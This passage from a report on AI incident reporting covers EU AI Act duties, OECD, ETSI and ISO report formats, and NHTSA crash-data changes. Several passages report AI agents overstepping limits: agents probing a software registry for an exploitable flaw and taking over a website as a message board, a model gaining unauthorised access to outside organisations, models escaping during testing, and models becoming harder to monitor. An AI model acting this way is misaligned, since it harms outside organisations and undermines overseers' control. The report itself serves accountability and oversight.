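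OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the breach, but commentators disagree on whether it had to. Fischer and Presta consider it unclear. The breach arguably caused none of the four harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but that guidance isn't binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be.

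The Code of Practice supports reporting, because its five-day deadline covers cyberattacks and its commitments apply throughout a model's life, including before release. But the Code is voluntary and can't extend the law. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches.

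OpenAI's other decisions suggest that it reads the duty narrowly. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, from September 2026, reports that OpenAI filed no formal report about RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers had revealed that OpenAI's agents targeted the registry in May, partly by looking for a way to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the claim about the flaw. OpenAI also did not report that its agents had turned a German-language website into an improvised message board.

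These decisions may all be defensible, because the Act doesn't make clear how severe an incident has to be. It is important for a company to keep its reasons for not reporting as carefully as the reports themselves. The Article 73 template includes a type of final report for incidents that turn out not to be reportable and a field for the explanation.

### The Commission's inquiry

The AI Office has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. It had judged the documents the companies had volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews's reporting. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests concerned security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. The requests cover the Hugging Face breach and an incident in which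 an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

The latest public account is from November 24, when *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised a report by the news outlet Rapporteur. The Commission wants to know how many incidents happened, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have changed their risk assessments and their security and safety practices. It has also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. By late November the Commission was still gathering information and had announced no finding or fine.

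Incidents are hard to count from a log because the number depends on the definition, and the Commission's may differ from the one a company used at the time. A company whose logs contain facts can count again under the Commission's definition, but if they contain only its own earlier verdicts, it can report only the incidents it already recognised. The company also needs to be able to reproduce its count, since a formal request under Article 91 of the Act has to mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

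### GovAI's proposals

GovAI, a research organisation, argues in its brief that the current rules don't reliably bring incidents to light. The public learned of the recent ones from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies whose systems were breached and the AI companies themselves. The brief makes seven recommendations:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
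3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to whoever is responsible for it.
5. Specify which data frontier developers have to preserve.
6. Test "safe harbor" arrangements, which give companies some legal protection if they report early and candidly.
7. Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

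The second recommendation would settle the dispute over models in testing. The first and fifth would affect logs the most.

**Near misses** are useful because they can reveal a weakness before it hurts anyone. The main objection to reporting them is that there would be too many reports. The shop's guardrails intervene 12,500 times a day, or about 4.6 million times a year, and almost all of these interventions are routine. Even the returns agent's paused refunds, at three a day, would produce about 1,100 reports a year. A workable rule would have to cover far fewer events. The US agencies' October guidance limits near misses to events with a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, which would exclude a refund paused only because it was large.

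Regulators could also ask for totals instead of individual reports. The Code of Practice already accepts combined data on near misses when they relate to a serious incident. Totals take less work to produce, but each company would need a stable definition of what it counts. Otherwise, a change in its guardrail would look like a change in risk.

The other objection is legal exposure, because a near-miss report is written evidence that a company knew about a weakness. If the weakness later causes harm, the victim's lawyers will want to see the report. The Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice. Bot Mutiny's list of incidents already includes a lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests, but the attorney general, who enforces SB 53,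 may pass them to other authorities. SB 53 also has no leniency provision for developers that report early.

GovAI's proposed safe harbor would encourage companies to report, but it could also protect a company that repeatedly reported the same weakness without fixing it. The seventh recommendation reduces that risk by requiring repairs and follow-up checks. Starting with a pilot also makes sense because there is no evidence yet of how AI companies would respond.

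**Data preservation** matters because a report can't include evidence that the company has already deleted. The amended AI Act lets the AI Office order companies under its supervision to keep data it needs to assess compliance, but an order can't restore deleted data. In the shop's case, the November 3 conversation was due for deletion on December 3, so if the sister had sent her message a week after that, the conversation would almost certainly have been gone.

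The shop therefore has an incident hold. As soon as an employee suspects a serious incident, a program copies the related records and conversations, along with the policy and detector versions, to a separate store and suspends their deletion. For the leaked address, the copies take up a few megabytes.

A law listing the data companies must preserve would add work for those that keep less today. It would also give them a way to justify to a data protection authority why they kept that data. If a lawyer later asked why other data was gone, they could show that they had kept what the law required. Whether the law reduced their overall burden would depend on the length of the list, and a list that included every prompt and reply would probably increase it.

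## When the reporting format itself changes

The shop controls its own log, but other organisations control the forms that its report mappings fill in. If a regulator renames a field, drops a permitted value or narrows what counts as an incident, a mapping that worked last month may produce a report that the regulator rejects or, worse, accepts with a wrong entry.

### From the OECD framework to the ETSI format

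The OECD, a policy organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, published a common framework for AI incident reports in February 2025. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, started with 88 criteria from four sources: the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, its monitor of AI incidents in the news, its portal for product recalls, and the independent AI Incident Database. They kept the 10 criteria that appeared in at least three of the four sources and added 19 others they considered essential.

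Seven of the resulting 29 criteria are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's relation to the incident, the submitter, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The framework lets countries make more of them mandatory.

In March 2026 ETSI, a European standards organisation, turned the framework into a data format, TS 104 158. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026) describes a directory for finding incident reports and related material. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) defines the report, which has 30 fields: the OECD's 29 criteria and the format's version. Eight are required, including the version.

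None of the 30 fields records the guardrail or policy version in force. The shop could put both in the free-text field for the AI product's name and version, but a recipient's software could not reliably find them there. The format also has no field for the date of detection or for whether a report is initial or final. Part 1 defines an identifier for each incident, but Part 2 has no field for it.

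The date, the country and the name of the AI system are all optional. If a customer and the shop both reported the same incident using only the required fields, the recipient might have little more than the titles and descriptions to match the two reports.

ETSI also changed some of the permitted values:

| OECD framework | ETSI format | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The severity list ends with "disaster" | The list ends with a second "incident" | A disaster has no value of its own |
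| "Public interest/critical infrastructure" is one type of harm | These are two types | A recipient can combine new counts but can't split old ones |
| Harm can be measured by "number of affected stakeholders" | The nearest value is "quantification" | The label no longer identifies what the number counts |
| AI tasks include "content generation" | No such value | An image generator has no matching task |

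The missing "disaster" is probably a slip, because Part 1 defines the term.

### Reading the ETSI format as a schema

Part 2 describes each field in words and then again in a JSON Schema. The specification makes both binding, but they disagree.

The schema doesn't load because it has 14 syntax errors: five missing commas, two missing quotation marks, one extra comma and six fields with an invalid type. A program that reads it stops at the fourth field, where the comma after "direct cause" is missing, so it can't check any reports against the schema. The line that should identify the edition of JSON Schema still contains the placeholder "tbd".

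Suppose the shop corrects the punctuation and makes the six invalid fields plain text. It then checks a report about the leaked address, written according to ETSI's descriptions:

```json
{
  "AICIECCversion": "1.0.1",
  "AICIECCtitle": "Support assistant disclosed a customer's address",
  "AICIECCincidentDescription": "A man used the address to find and injure her",
  "AICIECCsystemRelationship": ["contributing factor", "failure to act"],
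  "AICIECCsubmitterInformation": "Example Shop, 1 High Street, incidents@shop.example, AI system developer or provider",
  "AICIECCincidentMaterial": "Incident file 2026-11-A, on request",
  "AICIECCseverity": "Serious incident",
  "AICIECCharmType": ["physical", "human or fundamental rights"],
  "AICIECCdeploymentBreadth": "narrow deployment (e.g. company/city)"
}
```

The validator rejects five of the nine entries, including four of the eight required ones:

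| Field | Why the validator rejects the entry |
|---|---|
| `AICIECCsystemRelationship` | The description allows several answers, but the schema allows one |
| `AICIECCsubmitterInformation` | The description asks for a name and address, but the schema permits only six phrases, such as "AI system user" |
| `AICIECCseverity` | The description ignores capital letters, but the schema doesn't |
| `AICIECCharmType` | The description allows several answers, but the schema allows one |
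| `AICIECCdeploymentBreadth` | The schema has a comma after "e.g." |

The shop can get the report accepted by removing information. It would have to choose `physical` as the only harm and leave out the breach of the woman's rights. It would also have to reduce the submitter's details to "AI system developer or provider", so the recipient would have no contact name or email address.

Other faults let incorrect reports pass validation. In the schema, the description of `AICIECCincidentMaterial` is a copy of the one for the system's developer. If a programmer builds a web form from the schema, users will see a request for a company name where they should see one for evidence, and the validator will accept the name because the field allows any text.

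The schema also misspells `AICIECCmultipleSystems` as `AAICIECCmultipleSystems`. Because it allows unlisted fields, a report with the correct spelling passes, but a program that looks for the schema's spelling silently misses the field, as it would if a log field had been renamed.

Even the version field is unreliable. The description gives the first version as 1.0.0, but the schema gives 1.0.1. Both specify commas between the numbers but use full stops. The document is V1.1.1. Part 1 has the same conflict between 1.0.0 and 1.0.1, a heading that misspells `AICIEversion` as `AICIEverison`, and its own syntax errors.

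A schema that matched the description of harm types would look more like this:

```json
"AICIECCharmType": {
  "type": "array",
  "minItems": 1,
  "items": { "type": "string" }
}
```

This version accepts several answers as well as free-form ones, but it also accepts misspellings such as `phyiscal`. ETSI's description puts free-form answers in the same list as the standard values, so software can't tell a new kind of harm from a typo. The OECD's "other (specify)" option avoids this problem because a recipient can reject any value that is neither on the list nor marked as "other".

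ETSI does not appear to have published a corrected version by early December 2026. The faults would be easy to fix, but fixing them would be a breaking change. If a company had got its reports to pass by sending one harm type as plain text, a corrected schema that requires a list would reject them.

### The planned ISO standard

The OECD also asked ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, to turn its framework into a standard. The new standard, ISO/IEC 25870, will cover incident reports, whereas ISO/IEC 24970 covers logs. ISO lists ISO/IEC 25870 as an approved work item for which a working group has prepared a draft.

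In *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, project editor Garris describes a working draft with 36 data elements and a target date of October 19, 2027. The draft's guiding principle is backward compatibility with the OECD framework. Garris is also comparing the draft with other reporting systems, including those of the EU AI Act and California's SB 53.

However, the draft changes the meaning of "incident". The OECD distinguishes an incident, which causes harm, from a hazard, which could plausibly lead to an incident. The ISO/IEC draft uses "AI system incident" for any event that results or can result in harm, including near misses. If the shop had three harmful events and 40 near misses in a year, it would report three incidents and 40 hazards under the OECD's definitions but 43 incidents under the draft's. The yearly incident count would rise about fourteenfold even if the new format kept every OECD field.

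A mapping from the ETSI format to the ISO/IEC format couldn't restore terms such as "disaster" or "content generation" that were lost when a report used ETSI's lists. Someone would have to read the description or go back to the original facts.

### Crash reports for automated driving

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has changed its crash-reporting format while companies were using it. Since 2021 it has required named companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems, or driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a person supervises. NHTSA amended the order later in 2021 and again in 2023 and 2025, according to its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*.

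The 2023 amendment mainly changed field names and values. The change log in NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025) shows that "Highest Injury Severity" became "Highest Injury Severity Alleged". NHTSA also renamed the field for a system's version and added separate fields for hardware and software versions. It merged "Monthly Update" and "Other Update" into "Update", so an analyst can't separate new reports into the old types.

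NHTSA's new form took effect on May 15, 2023, so the June data release stopped at May 14 and used only the old fields. The July release introduced the new fields, along with a log of every change. The log also records faults in the published data, such as narratives cut short by invalid characters in the first release. It helps analysts tell whether a shift in the data comes from how the data was recorded or published, or from what happened on the roads.

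The 2025 amendment also changed which crashes count. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on June 16 of that year. Its effects on the data include these:

| Change | Effect on the data |
|---|---|
| A minor crash counts only if damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated vehicle was the only vehicle involved or struck something | Fewer reports of other drivers bumping into automated vehicles |
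| Normally only one company reports each crash | Fewer reports per crash |
| Companies with nothing to report no longer file each month | No report can mean no crash or a missing report |
| Charts sort crashes by the system in use, not by the equipment on the vehicle | A crash can move to another chart |

Suppose an operator of driverless taxis has 100 crashes a month. In 28 of them, its taxi hits something. In another 30, a different vehicle hits the taxi and causes less than $1,000 of damage, with no injury or other serious result. The new rule excludes those 30 crashes, so reported crashes fall by 30% even if the roads are no safer. The share in which the taxi hit something rises from 28% to 40%, which makes the taxis' driving look worse even if it hasn't changed.

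NHTSA dropped the empty monthly reports to save companies work, but those reports had confirmed that a company was still reporting, like the heartbeat in the shop's log. When a company files nothing, NHTSA now has less evidence that there were no crashes to report, although companies still face penalties if they fail to report one.

The new charts leave out crashes for which the system in use is unknown, so they could show an improvement just because such crashes became more common. NHTSA publishes these cases in a separate "Other" file, so an analyst who downloads all three files can add them back.

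NHTSA archived the older reports without converting them to the new format and started new files for everything it received from June 16, 2025. This prevents anyone from mistaking an old record for one collected under the new rules, but a program that reads only the current files misses four years of history. Waymo runs driverless taxis and uses these files for its public safety statistics. In release notes that September, Waymo (2025) announced that it had integrated the changed requirements into its data, and its list of sources included a separate file labelled for the second amendment.

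The crash data therefore has a break in series in June 2025. The new damage threshold applies only to less severe crashes, so comparing crashes with a death or an airbag deployment is safer than comparing totals. An analyst would still have to use NHTSA's incident identifier to count each crash once, because the rule on duplicate reports changed on the same day.

Consumer Reports objected in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) that the order drops some reports it used to require and does little about companies that underreport crashes. NHTSA says the changes keep the safety benefits and remove unnecessary work. Both could be partly right, since minor bumps caused by other drivers reveal little about defects but are useful for calculating how often automated vehicles crash.

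The format will probably change again. Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements for automated driving* reports that the agency plans a permanent rule, which may cover more incidents and require companies to report their fleet sizes and miles driven. Companies don't have to give NHTSA those figures now, so its data can't show whether an operator has many crashes because its vehicles are dangerous or because it has many vehicles. The planned rule could again make older and newer crash counts hard to compare, but if it requires those figures, NHTSA could calculate crash rates.

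The EU's database of platform moderation decisions also changed its format in 2025. Online platforms file a statement of reasons there when they remove or restrict a user's content. Large platforms file these statements with software, so a new format affects that software as well as the tools researchers use to count the statements. A researcher tracking one kind of content through 2025 should first check that its category covers the same decisions before and after the change.

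### When "AI" becomes "super intelligence"

A format's vocabulary can change, sometimes incompletely, even if its fields stay the same. One example is the US government's switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence" (SI) in autumn 2026. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017, last updated September 30, 2026) uses the new term in its title and menus, but it still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework", and some web addresses still contain "artificial-intelligence".

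Most writing about AI uses "superintelligence" (SI) to mean a system far more capable than any person, but NIST now uses the term for its whole AI programme. Someone at the shop who took it in the narrower sense could conclude that a federal form for SI incidents didn't apply to an ordinary support assistant.

The shop's mapping therefore treats "SI" and "AI" as two labels for one field, and records which authority used each label and since when. The log keeps its own name for the field. The shop searches federal guidance for both terms, because a saved search for "AI incident" would miss a document titled "SI incident" without returning an error. The rule applies only to US federal documents. The ISO/IEC draft still uses "AI system incident", so one event may need a different label in each report.

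### Whether to fix a common format early

Perset and colleagues argue that countries should agree on a format before they set up their reporting systems, because aligning them later would be costly and inefficient. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 25870 Artificial intelligence*, the proposal for the ISO/IEC standard, adds that separate national formats would cause confusion, hinder cross-border cooperation and make compliance harder for international companies, though neither source estimates the cost.

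Translation work grows quickly as the number of formats increases. Translating directly between six formats takes 15 crosswalks, one for each pair. With a common format, it takes only six, one from each format to the common one. Adding a seventh format takes six more crosswalks with direct translation, but only one more with a common format.

Incident databases already differ in how they classify incidents. According to Perset and colleagues, the AI Incident Database uses two classification schemes, with 70 and 18 criteria, while the OECD's monitor uses 27 criteria. A researcher who wants to count physical injuries across both databases has to decide which categories match, and another researcher may decide differently. A standard schema would let researchers make that decision once and publish it.

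ETSI argues for a minimal format in Part 1. It found that AI safety and AI security need different information, that requirements would be "constantly evolving", and that there are three groups of users: independent collectors of incident reports, government repositories, and companies that handle vulnerabilities in their own products. A single detailed format might not suit any of these groups for long.

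ETSI handles format changes with a directory record that has seven fields. Five are required: the version, and the resource's type, name, address and contact. A resource can be a report database, a specification or another directory. Any organisation can run a directory and copy entries from others, so no central body has to approve a new format before people can find reports that use it.

This design has few parts that can fail, but it leaves more work to researchers. A directory entry can lead a researcher to six databases, whose categories the researcher must reconcile before counting anything. ETSI also offers little evidence that the design works. It took the idea from GCVE, a decentralised system for numbering software vulnerabilities, which ETSI describes in the same sentence as "newly emerged" and "well-established". Vulnerability records may also be an easier case, because people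 can agree that two reports concern the same flaw in the same program more readily than they can agree on how serious a harm was.

ETSI relies on a common format, Part 2, as well as the directory. Part 2 also reprints a report card for AI flaws that Sean McGregor and colleagues proposed in 2025, so it contains two candidate schemas.

The two positions conflict less if they apply to different fields. Dates, identifiers, software versions and policy versions seldom change in meaning, and nobody can match two reports without them, so it makes sense to standardise and require them now. Categories of harm and severity depend on laws and judgments that are still changing, so a version number and an "other" value matter more for them than a final list. The OECD and ETSI formats instead require severity and harm type, and make the date and the AI system optional.

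One argument for the OECD's choice is that members of the public can also submit reports. Someone who received a harmful answer may not know which system produced it, and a strict form might keep them from reporting it. A format could avoid this problem by requiring technical facts only from companies that run or develop the system.

### Sending reports while the format changes

The shop follows four steps for every outside format.

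1. **Pin the version.** The mapping names the exact edition of the format, and the shop keeps a copy of it. For the ETSI format, the version field isn't enough, so the mapping also identifies the published document and the shop's list of corrections:

```yaml
mapping: etsi-incident-report
mapping_version: 1
format_document: TS 104 158-2 V1.1.1
format_published: 2026-03
version_sent: "1.0.1"
schema_file: annex-a-corrected.json
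schema_corrections: corrections-v1.md
```

2. **Validate before sending.** A program checks the report against the corrected schema, and a person compares it with the incident file. The person is there to catch a company name in the evidence field, which the program would accept. The shop sends its corrections to the recipient in advance, because the recipient's validator may follow a different reading. If a report still fails close to a legal deadline, the shop sends it anyway by whatever route the recipient accepts, with a note about the fault.

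3. **Keep the submitted copy.** The shop stores the exact file, the time of submission, the confirmation number and the mapping version. It never recreates an old report from the log, because today's mapping could give a different result. An update is a new file that repeats all the information, as NHTSA requires, so a reader can understand it without finding the earlier versions.

4. **Retest at each revision.** The shop keeps 20 invented incidents, including a near miss, an incident with two kinds of harm and one with an unknown cause. When a format changes, it runs them through the old and new mappings and compares the reports field by field. The compliance officer approves each difference or has the mapping corrected.

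The fourth step depends on someone noticing the revision. NHTSA published its 2023 amendment 40 days before it took effect and its 2025 amendment 53 days before. Quarterly checks could have missed either one until after the new rules applied, so the shop checks each format monthly and again before sending a report.

During a changeover, the shop keeps both mappings ready. If it sent an initial report in the old format and learns new facts after the switch, the recipient may want the update in the new format. The shop asks which format to use and fills it in from the incident file, because a converted copy of the earlier report would lack anything the old format had left out.
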